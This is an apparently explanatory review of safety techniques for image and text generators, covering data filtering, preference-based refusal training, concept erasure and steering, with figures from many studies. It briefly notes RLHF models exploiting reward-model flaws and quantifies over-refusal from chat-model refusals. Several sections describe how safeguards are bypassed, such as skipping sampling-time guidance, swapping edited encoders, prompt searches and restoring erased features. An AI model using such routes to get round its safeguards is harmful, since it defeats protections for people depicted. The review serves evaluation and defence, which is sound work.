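Removing images of children from the training data also affected harmless pictures. One filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and filtered models produced fewer young women for the prompts "woman" and "mother". Scores on a standard measure of overall image quality mostly did not change significantly, so a developer has to test individual concepts to notice such losses.

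Outsiders know little about how well commercial filters work. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI does not disclose the recall of its training-data classifiers or how much data they removed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues complained about the same lack of disclosure among LLM developers. A company that wants to rely on a supplier's filter should ask which concepts the filter targets, what recall it achieved on a labelled sample, and how the model compares with one trained on unfiltered data.

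### What users add at run time

LLMs can also combine what they have learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which LLMs inferred general knowledge from scattered information. It lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering. The risk is probably smaller for detailed technical instructions than for pictures, because a laboratory procedure may fail if one step is wrong, while a fake photograph only has to look convincing.

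A user can also supply the missing knowledge directly. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models performed well when given a passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made them worse at using the passages, but no defence withstood supplied passages combined with further training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that a model can acquire missing abilities by searching online.

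With text, the additional danger may be modest because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the relevant passage could read it without the model. This reasoning does not apply to image editing. A user who uploads a colleague's portrait does not already have a fake nude of her, and the model can make one without having seen her face in training.

A filter against sexual images could still keep the model from learning the sexual half of the combination, but experience with Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that relying on such a filter is risky. Creţu and colleagues tested prompts and further training but not the editing of uploaded photographs, so their results do not establish how much the filter would help with editing. Because a training-data filter does not check uploads, a service that accepts photographs still needs to check each image together with its prompt.

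## Training the model to refuse or to produce something safe

A model trained on filtered data can still produce much of what its developer wants to prevent, especially if it generates images. The developer can then train it further so that it responds to dangerous requests with a different output. For an LLM, that output is usually a refusal. An image model can't refuse in words, so the developer has to decide what image it should produce instead.

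### How a language model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good responses, including refusals of dangerous requests, and trains the model to predict those responses. This stage uses only good responses, so it does not directly train the model against bad ones.

In the second stage, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the better one. The judge picks the refusal if the prompt asks for a nerve agent but the helpful answer if it asks how to kill a frozen program, so the model learns not to refuse because of a single word like "kill". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that these judgements are often easier to collect than expert answers.

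An older way to use the comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer trains a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then trains the LLM to earn high rewards while staying close to the original model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as unstable and says it takes a lot of computation, because every update needs new samples from the current model. The LLM can also learn to give answers that earn high rewards only because of flaws in the reward model.

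Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the comparisons directly, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l is

p(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The ideal result of RLHF is a model π that satisfies

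r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the LLM after the first stage, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly RLHF ties the new model to the old one. The term Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two rewards. Putting the second formula into the first gives the DPO loss:

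L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])]

The LLM being trained is π_θ, with weights θ. The preferred answer y_w is a refusal if the prompt is dangerous, y_l is the rejected answer, and E is the average over all comparisons.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the number inside σ becomes 0.69, σ becomes 2/3, and the loss falls to 0.41. A comparison changes the model's weights more when the model still ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate if comparisons were not weighted this way.

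DPO needs the probability of a complete output. For an LLM, this is the product of its token probabilities, but a diffusion model has no comparably simple way to compute it for an image.

### Choosing between two pictures

The same picture can emerge from countless sequences of half-finished images, and its probability depends on all of them. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) uses two steps to avoid calculating this probability, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. First, it uses Jensen's inequality to set an upper limit on the loss over the whole path from noise to image, and training reduces that limit instead of the loss itself. Then it replaces the probability of each denoising step with the error in the network's noise estimate, treating a small error as a high probability.

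Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the resulting loss. A program adds noise to the preferred picture x⁺ and the rejected picture x⁻, at the same randomly chosen step. For each picture it computes the squared error of the noise estimate, ℓ, once with the network in training and once with a frozen reference network:

Δ = [ℓ_θ(x⁺) − ℓ_ref(x⁺)] − [ℓ_θ(x⁻) − ℓ_ref(x⁻)]

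L = −log σ(−β · T · ω · Δ)

T is the number of denoising steps, and ω is a weight that depends on how noisy the chosen step is. β has a minus sign before it because a smaller error is better.

Suppose both networks start with an error of 0.10 on each picture. After some training, the new network's error is 0.08 on the preferred picture and 0.13 on the rejected one. Δ is then −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05. If β · T · ω is 20, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss would also fall if the new network's error rose on both pictures but rose more on the rejected one, so this kind of training can damage image quality.

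Preference training ordinarily favors the picture that people like better. For safety training, the developer has to choose which of two pictures the model should prefer for each dangerous prompt. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a method also published as SafetyDPO, uses a safe picture of nearly the same scene as the preferred one. The team began with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories. An LLM wrote a prompt that contained a concept, then rewrote the prompt without it, and the image model drew both versions. This produced 23,690 pairs, of which the team used 15,690 for training.

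Their loss has two parts, both of which favor the safe picture. The part that uses the unsafe prompt teaches the model to leave out the harmful details, and the part that uses the safe prompt keeps it following harmless instructions. The team trained a separate LoRA for each of seven categories, then merged them. For each neuron, the merged version keeps the values from the LoRA that most often had the strongest response across a sample of 100 unsafe prompts.

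Liu and colleagues also tried imitating a refusal with either a plain black image or the harmful image with a warning sign on top. In the table below, FID measures how much the statistics of two image collections differ, so lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well images match their prompts, so higher is better. They computed both on harmless captions.

| Preferred picture for an unsafe prompt | Unsafe images | FID | CLIPScore |
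|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 21% | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Harmful image with a warning sign | 16% | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Safe picture of a similar scene | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The safe picture probably worked best because it differs from the harmful one mainly in the details that the model should avoid. A black image differs in everything, so the comparison shows little about what was wrong. The warning sign may change too little, leaving much of the harmful picture visible around it. It scored slightly better on quality, but more than twice as many images were unsafe.

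### How well safety training works on images

The unsafe share of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 51% to 7% on Liu and colleagues' own test prompts. On two sets of human-written prompts, it fell from 36% to 11% and from 52% to 16%. For Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model, the share fell from 49% to 9% on the first set. The detectors also flagged 6% of images generated from ordinary photo captions, so some of the remaining 7% may be false alarms.

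Lei and colleagues got a much weaker result when they tested SafetyDPO as a baseline for their own method. They used prompts from the same dataset and the same two detectors, but the share of unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 43.2% to 36.3%, a reduction of 16%, compared with 86% in the original paper. The teams may have used different weights, settings or samples of prompts, and each had an interest in making its own method look good.

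Results may also vary from one training run to the next. Liu and colleagues measured unsafe shares of 10%, 16% and 17% with 10%, 25% and 50% of the training data, and 7% with all of it. More data should not normally make a model less safe, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. An operator should test the exact weights it will deploy rather than rely on the published figure.

FID and CLIPScore can miss damage to harmless pictures. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used TIFA, which checks whether a picture matches its prompt by asking questions about it. Models with safety training did substantially worse than their FID and CLIPScore results suggested. They made mistakes in the number of objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. For example, if the prompt asks for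 three red cups to the left of a kettle, a picture with only two cups can still look good and match the prompt's general subject.

Yousaf and colleagues connect these errors to the text encoder, where the embeddings of different prompts had moved closer together. *SafeCtrl* (2025) raises the related objection that SafetyDPO, by changing the whole model, can alter parts of a picture that were already safe. *SafeCtrl* uses preference pairs to train a separate module that locates the harmful region during sampling and suppresses only that region.

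### Retraining the text encoder

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, leave the diffusion network alone and retrain only the text encoder. Their method minimises

L_u − λ · L_e

L_u is the average distance between the old and new embeddings of safe prompts, which should stay small. L_e measures how much the embeddings of unsafe prompts have changed and is largest when the new embedding is at right angles to the old one. λ, set to 0.2, balances the two. The training set contained 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where people share images and prompts.

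SafeText was tested by generating pictures with the same seed before and after training and counting the exposed body parts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, training removed an average of 98.7% to 99.4% of these, depending on which of four sets of handwritten prompts was used. On five other models, it removed 90.2% to 99.6%. SafeText also changed pictures for harmless prompts less than six other methods did. It scored 0.206 to 0.218 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, while none of the others scored below 0.502.

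The direction of the embedding mattered more than its length. Rotating the embeddings of unsafe prompts removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts, while lengthening the embeddings by an equal amount removed only 35.7%. This result is compatible with *No Safe Dose*, where removing a direction from the prompts had no benefit, because that study removed the same average direction from every prompt, while SafeText learns to move unsafe prompts and leave safe ones nearly in place.

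A removal rate of 99% does not mean that 99% of the prompts are safe. Over 1,000 prompts, ten pictures could still be just as explicit as before. The method also covers only nudity and sexual content. It moves an unsafe prompt away from its old meaning without specifying a new one, whereas SafetyDPO gives the model a particular safe picture as a target. Hu and colleagues tested only text prompts. An uploaded photograph does not pass through the text encoder, so their results don't show how well the method would protect someone whose picture a user wants to edit.

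### Preferences that differ between users

Lei and colleagues question whether everyone should have the same limits. A medical teacher, for example, may need anatomical pictures that a parent would want to block. They simulated 1,000 users by sampling attributes such as age, religion and health, and used an LLM to infer what each user would want to avoid. A small add-on passes the user's profile to the image network's cross-attention layers.

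During training, the model learns to prefer the safe picture if the user's profile bans violence and the violent one if the profile allows it. On SDXL, 58.0% of images were unsafe without the add-on. With it, the share fell to 39.0% under the most permissive of five test profiles and 9.6% under the strictest. With SafetyDPO, which treats all users alike, 46.5% were unsafe.

An LLM judged that 68.4% of the images respected the user's limits, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative. The add-on worked less well on harmful concepts missing from its training data. A second detector, a model that reads images and text, judged 35.2% of the images of these concepts unsafe, compared with 12.4% for familiar concepts. The users were simulated, so real people may want something different from what the LLM inferred.

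Personal settings suit content that may upset the viewer, but they don't help when the harm falls on someone else. A user who tolerates nudity cannot consent on behalf of a colleague shown nude in an image. Lei and colleagues recommend a fixed minimum for all users that blocks material such as child sexual abuse material. They also prefer letting users choose their own limits to guessing those limits from age or religion, which could lead to stereotyping.

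### One prompt, many harmful pictures

Each training pair described so far contrasts one safe picture with one harmful picture. But a dangerous prompt can lead to many different harmful pictures, depending on the seed, and a model that has learned to avoid one may still produce another. *Towards Seed-Robust Safety Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, therefore trains the model against several harmful pictures at once.

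Noise contrastive alignment, an existing method for this kind of training, had two faults when the researchers extended it to diffusion models. One part of its loss could penalise safe pictures, and it suppressed all harmful pictures equally, however severe they were. Their version removes the faulty part and sets a separate preference for the safe picture over each harmful one. Counted per seed, 6.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 11.1% for the best earlier method, a reduction of 44%. However, a user who keeps trying new seeds still has a good chance of success.

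*Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also takes severity into account. It trains a separate model to score how harmful a picture is, then trains the generator to keep that score low while still producing pictures that people like.

### Refusals in text diffusion models

Image diffusion models make pictures and work on the whole output together, whereas most LLMs produce text from left to right. Diffusion language models help separate the effects of these two differences because they produce text by denoising. LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion) start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, not necessarily in order.

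Diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream can learn to refuse, so denoising does not rule out refusal. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) identifies the ten tokens most typical of each model's refusals, and both lists include "sorry", "cannot" and "unable". For 95% of harmless prompts, such tokens together received less than 0.6% of the probability in LLaDA and less than 0.3% in Dream. The main obstacle for image models is that they output pictures rather than text.

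The order in which a model writes its answer still affects how well refusal training works. *Beyond Token Positions* finds that safety depends most on the first denoising steps and the first positions in the answer, and its own safeguard acts only on the first eight steps and the first eight positions. An ordinary LLM always writes the opening first, so a refusal there shapes everything that follows. A diffusion language model may write a later part of the answer before it has settled the opening, and in that case training that mainly affects how an answer begins may have little effect.

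*A2D* (2025) addresses this weakness by training the model at every position. The method hides a random selection of words in a harmful answer and trains the model to fill each gap with the marker that normally ends a text, instead of the missing word. The proportion of hidden words varies from very few to all of them, so the training covers nearly finished answers as well as nearly blank ones. This is meant to make the model stop whenever harmful text appears, whatever order it writes in. A second set of training examples is meant to keep the model useful for other requests.

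This end marker resembles the black image that Liu and colleagues tried, since both replace harmful content with nothing. The black image may have worked poorly partly because an image model rarely has a reason to produce one, whereas a text model uses the end marker all the time.

### A language model in front of the generator

When a chat model handles requests for a generator, it can refuse them itself. In the image system that OpenAI introduced in March 2025, filters still checked the prompt and the finished picture if the chat model accepted a request.

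OpenAI measured what the chat model's refusals added to those filters. It hired outside testers to look for ways around the safeguards, turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, and ran the system with and without chat refusals. With the filters alone, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding unsafe outcomes and 0.941 for avoiding over-refusal. Adding chat refusals raised the first score to 0.971 and lowered the second to 0.856. The table converts these scores into failure rates and adds two other tests.

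| Test | Unsafe, filters alone | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Over-refused, filters alone | Over-refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' conversations | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the testers' conversations, chat refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe outcomes that the filters had missed, but more than doubled over-refusals. If each rate is a share of the requests it applies to, the system produced 16 fewer violations and refused 85 more permitted requests for every 1,000 forbidden requests and 1,000 permitted ones. That is about five permitted images refused for each violation prevented. On the synthetic conversations, the ratio is between 11 and 12 to one.

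In the real-world scenarios, both rates changed by only 0.3 percentage points, but permitted requests are presumably far more common than forbidden ones in actual use. If 1% of a million requests were forbidden and the same rates applied, chat refusals would prevent 30 violations and block 2,970 legitimate pictures. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the kind of violation. A service might accept it to prevent sexual images of children, but probably not to prevent slightly too much blood in a battle scene. The real-world test used only text prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect on requests to edit photographs.

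The chat model probably over-refuses because it has to decide before the picture is generated. A filter on the output can detect that a request for "a shot of the president" produced an ordinary portrait. Refusing in advance works better when the wording of the request is enough to tell whether it should be refused. For example, OpenAI added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist, and users normally have to name the artist to get one.

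### Safe completions

The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can respond with a safe completion instead of refusing. If someone asks for a graphic battlefield scene, for instance, the picture might show the soldiers and the landscape without the wounds. A language model can make this change in the plan before the image generator starts. SafetyDPO trains an image generator to make similar changes itself.

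OpenAI tested the system with prompts it had designed to produce violations. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined the result. In the faster instant mode, 22.0% of pictures violated policy (685 of 3,112), compared with 6.7% in thinking mode (464 of 6,944). The thinking-mode total is larger because OpenAI ran those prompts again after the first run produced too few violations to measure the filters accurately.

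OpenAI attributes the difference to training in safe completions, but the thinking mode also searches the web and plans its pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training. The advantage almost disappears after filtering, because the filters catch a smaller share of the violations in thinking mode. Undetected violations made up about 0.9% of all pictures in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. Safe completions would matter more in a product with weak filters.

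Unlike the March 2025 results, these don't include a figure for permitted requests. A system that answered every request with a harmless landscape would have a violation rate of zero. To measure how often safe completions spoil legitimate work, a tester has to send permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a medical illustration or a scene from a war film, and check whether each picture matches the prompt. Counting refusals would not reveal the problem, because the user always receives a picture.

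A monitor can read a system's reasoning only if a language model writes it out before the output appears, which Images 2.0 does only in thinking mode. A diffusion language model's unfinished answers are readable, but they are drafts and contain reasoning only if the model has learned to include it in the text. OpenAI says the safety monitor in Images 2.0 checks what goes into the image tool and what comes out, but does not mention a check on the planning in between.

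## Removing or suppressing concepts inside an image model

Preference training changes how an image model responds to broad categories of dangerous prompts, but sometimes a developer wants to remove something more specific from a finished model, such as nudity, a cartoon character or a living painter's style. Researchers call this concept erasure. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes it from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples. Developers can't list every image from which a model learned what a naked body looks like, so concept erasure usually starts from a description of the concept.

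### Unlearning and steering in language models

LLM researchers use the word "unlearning" more loosely, and often mean the removal of a whole topic. One well-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next. The developer needs two collections of text, one on the hazardous topic and one on ordinary subjects. With h for the activations at a chosen layer, training reduces

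L = ‖h_θ(hazardous text) − k·u‖² + α‖h_θ(ordinary text) − h_frozen(ordinary text)‖²

The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, k sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and α balances the two parts. The first part scrambles the model's internal representation of the hazardous topic. The second keeps its other representations close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. When the topic comes up after training, the later layers receive activations they cannot use, so the answers get worse.

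Activation steering changes a model's activations rather than its weights. An engineer records the activations for prompts with and without a concept, computes the average difference, and adds or subtracts it while the model generates output. This requires no training, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip this step.

Some methods for suppressing or removing concepts in image models act during sampling, while others change the model's weights. Two of the most influential methods come from the same formula.

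### Guidance towards a prompt and away from it

That formula is classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to denoise images both with and without a description, by randomly deleting the description from some of the training examples. During generation, the network estimates the noise twice at each step. Let ε(xₜ, c, t) be its estimate with prompt c and ε(xₜ, t) its estimate with no prompt. The system combines them as

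ε̃ = ε(xₜ, t) + s · [ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)]

The difference in brackets is the prompt's contribution, and a guidance scale s above 1 amplifies it. For example, if the estimate for one number in the array is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the combined estimate at s = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45.

This strengthens the prompt's effect because, by Bayes' rule, the probability that c describes an image x is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), and the difference in brackets corresponds to the gradient of the logarithm of that ratio. A positive weight on the difference therefore moves the image towards fitting the prompt, and a negative weight moves it away. Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's estimates are not exact, so the difference need not match the gradient of any actual classifier.

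### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, use the negative direction as a safeguard. At each step, the network makes a third estimate for a fixed text S, which lists 20 unwanted things, including hate, nudity, blood and weapons. The combined estimate becomes

ε̄ = ε(xₜ, t) + s · [ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(xₜ, S, t) − ε(xₜ, t)]

The weight μ has a separate value for each number in the array. It is zero where the estimate for the user's prompt exceeds the estimate for S by at least a threshold λ. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two estimates, up to 1.

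In the example above, suppose the estimate for S is 0.6. The prompt's estimate of 0.5 is lower, so μ takes its full value, γ is 0.4, and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55 instead of 2.45. If the estimate for S were 0.3, the prompt's estimate would exceed it by 0.2. That difference is above the threshold in all but the strongest setting, so the result would stay at 2.45 in those weaker settings. The method can therefore change some parts of a picture and leave others unchanged.

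Schramowski and colleagues tested four strengths of the safeguard on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts people had written for Stable Diffusion. They generated ten images per prompt and used two classifiers to find inappropriate ones. The weaker strengths leave the first steps untouched so the model can set the composition before the safeguard changes the details. The FID scores, where lower is better, come from separate, harmless captions.

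| Setting | Steps before the safeguard starts | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.76 |

The medium setting tended to put a naked figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings added more clothing. At the maximum setting, about 9% of images were still flagged, but many of these were probably false alarms because the classifiers' false positive rate was about the same. FID got worse with each increase in strength, but more than 60% of the people who compared the images judged the safeguarded ones at least as good as the originals.

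The averages include some bad cases. For the worst of 25 prompts, an estimated 96% of images were inappropriate without the safeguard and an estimated 60% were inappropriate at its maximum setting.

Safe Latent Diffusion works only if the model has learned the concepts it should avoid. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise developers not to remove all inappropriate material from the training data. Their results weaken this advice, because combining the method with Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data, worked better than either safeguard alone. As with activation steering, someone who downloads the model can bypass the method, in this case by leaving out the third estimate.

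### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained the weights so that they would steer away from a concept without any change to sampling. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), aims for a new model θ that satisfies

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

where θ* is the original model and η sets the strength. The better an image x fits the concept c, the less likely the new model is to produce it. Applying Bayes' rule, taking gradients and replacing them with noise estimates gives the training target:

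ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) ← ε(xₜ, t) − η[ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)]

The estimates on the right come from the original model. They form the guidance formula with s = −η. One training step to erase nudity goes as follows:

1. The network in training starts from random noise with the prompt "nudity" and stops at a randomly chosen step t, which leaves a half-finished image xₜ.
2. A frozen copy of the original network estimates the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without.
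3. The program multiplies the difference between the two estimates by η and subtracts it from the estimate without the prompt. The result is the target.
4. The network in training estimates the noise in the same image with the prompt "nudity", and the program adjusts its weights to bring this estimate closer to the target.

With the numbers used above, the original model's estimate for the concept is 0.5, and the target at η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the estimate without a prompt remains 0.2, ordinary guidance now gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05. Ordinary sampling therefore pushes the image away from the concept whenever the prompt names it.

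Gandikota and colleagues trained the erased model for 1,000 steps with one example per step. They needed no pictures, because the erased model learns entirely from the frozen model. By comparison, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU hours. On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, version 2.0 produced 417, and the erased model 134.

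Which weights to change depends on the concept being removed. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the image network, so it suits removing a style that users have to request by name. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits removing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt does not mention it. Using ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style also removed aspects of that style from images in other artists' styles.

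ESD-x worked well on the styles of modern artists. Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. Genuine works by the artist scored 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and pictures from models with the style erased 1.12. Safe Latent Diffusion, with the artist's name as the unwanted concept, was less effective, scoring 2.00.

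Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. On average, ESD-u reduced the share of images in which a classifier recognised the target object from 78.2% to 12.6%, but for churches the share fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The model sometimes removed only a distinctive feature, such as the crosses on churches, and still drew the buildings.

### Editing cross-attention directly

Some methods calculate the new weights in one step instead of training them. In a cross-attention layer, two matrices turn each word's embedding into a key and a value. The key helps determine which parts of the image the word affects, and the value determines what the word adds there. Changing these matrices can make "Pikachu" add the same thing as "mouse".

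*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a widely used version, UCE. The developer chooses a set E of concepts to erase, a replacement c* for each of them, and a set P of concepts to preserve. If W° is the old matrix, the new matrix W minimises

Σ_E ‖W c_i − W° c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W° c_j‖² + λ‖W − W°‖²

The first sum makes each erased concept behave like its replacement, and the second keeps the preserved concepts as they were. As *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, the last term protects other concepts and ensures that the equation has a solution:

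W = W° (Σ_E c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ + λI)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ + λI)⁻¹

In a simplified case, "cat" and "dog" have embeddings of length 1 at right angles. The developer replaces "cat" with "dog", preserves "dog", and sets λ to 0.1. After the edit, "cat" produces 9% of its old output plus 91% of the output for "dog", while "dog" is unchanged. Real embeddings overlap, so the edit also moves "kitten" towards "dog". That may be useful when removing cats, but it is a problem if removing one artist's style also changes the output for another artist who painted similar subjects.

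*Empty SPACE* builds on UCE with a repeated edit that leaves many entries of the matrix at zero. MACE, another successor, trains a LoRA for each concept and combines them with a direct calculation, which lets it erase up to 100 concepts. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that MACE depends on a denoising schedule, so it does not work on autoregressive models. UCE works on any model with linear cross-attention projections, whether or not it uses diffusion.

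Developers can also intervene in the text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only the encoder's first block, but trains it so that the final block's representation of the concept moves in a chosen direction. This is close to RMU's approach for LLMs. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a developer can transfer an edited CLIP encoder to other image models that use CLIP. By the same reasoning, someone could replace an open model's edited encoder with the original.

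### Suppressing individual features

A single activation usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it difficult to change one concept without affecting others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as fur or brushstrokes. A common type computes

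z = TopK(ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

where h is the original activation, z the list of features and ĥ the reconstruction. W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are weights that training sets, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) finds the features most closely associated with a concept and suppresses them while the model generates an image. It resembles activation steering in LLMs, but an engineer can inspect the features before changing them.

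Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, describe two successors that train the autoencoder to separate concepts more cleanly. They also cite work showing that SAE features can reliably detect a concept, but that changing them directly can push activations outside their normal range and spoil the image. As with Safe Latent Diffusion, a user who controls sampling can omit the safeguard.

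### Is the concept really gone?

Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later tests contradict this. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model might avoid a concept after erasure. In destruction-based removal, the model has lost the ability to draw the concept, while in guidance-based avoidance it still has the ability but the prompt leads it to draw something else. Both can produce the same harmless picture for an ordinary prompt.

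To tell them apart, the researchers tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. Five of the methods were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE, which repeats a direct edit to catch inputs that still produce the concept, and STEREO, which alternates a search for such inputs with further erasure. The other two were gradient ascent, which trains the model to become worse at drawing the concept, and the task-vector method, which first makes the model better at drawing it and then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

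The researchers looked for remaining knowledge in several ways:

- Two automatic searches looked for inputs that bring the concept back, one among encoded prompts (textual inversion) and one aimed at the prompt's wording (UnlearnDiffAtk).
- For inpainting, they hid part of a picture of the concept and let the erased model fill the gap.
- In the completion test, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finished the picture.
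- They added extra noise during sampling, which makes the model explore other possible pictures, and kept the best result of several runs.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the percentage for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Search of encoded prompts | Search of wording | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
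|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Every method seems to work on ordinary prompts, where the concept appears in at most 4.4% of images. The methods differ much more clearly under the search of encoded prompts, which brought the concept back in 71.2% of images after UCE, not far below the unedited model's 78.0% in the completion test. Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and both versions of ESD mostly avoid the concept, while gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it.

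A developer who ran only one of these tests could choose the wrong method. RECE does better than the task vector when the search covers the prompt's wording, but much worse when it covers encoded prompts. STEREO resists both searches and the extra noise, but the concept returned in 21.2% of pictures when the original model had done the first ten steps. This result partly reflects the original model's contribution, since the half-finished image may already contain the object's outline. But gradient ascent kept the figure at 3.2%, so the outline alone was not enough to bring the concept back.

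The inpainting percentages are less informative, because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part left visible. The task-vector model resisted the search of encoded prompts, but it still filled in a recognisable version of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting. An uploaded photograph also gives a model visual context, so an operator that offers photo editing should not rely on text-only tests.

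Shi and colleagues published a different kind of test in November 2026. They compared the activations of the original and erased models, found 30 features whose response to the concept had weakened, and added the original response back during sampling without changing the prompts or weights. They applied the test to six erasure methods, two of them from 2026, and to 13 concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough successfully erased examples to test, and the concept returned in 40 of those.

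| Type of concept | Combinations tested | Concept returned |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

The newer methods did not consistently outperform the older ones. When the erased concept was a cat, a detector still recognised one in 72% of images with SPEED and 81% with SDErasure, both from 2026, compared with 76% with UCE and 10% with ESD-u, both from 2023. For nudity, the figure was 74% with SPEED and 48% with ESD-u.

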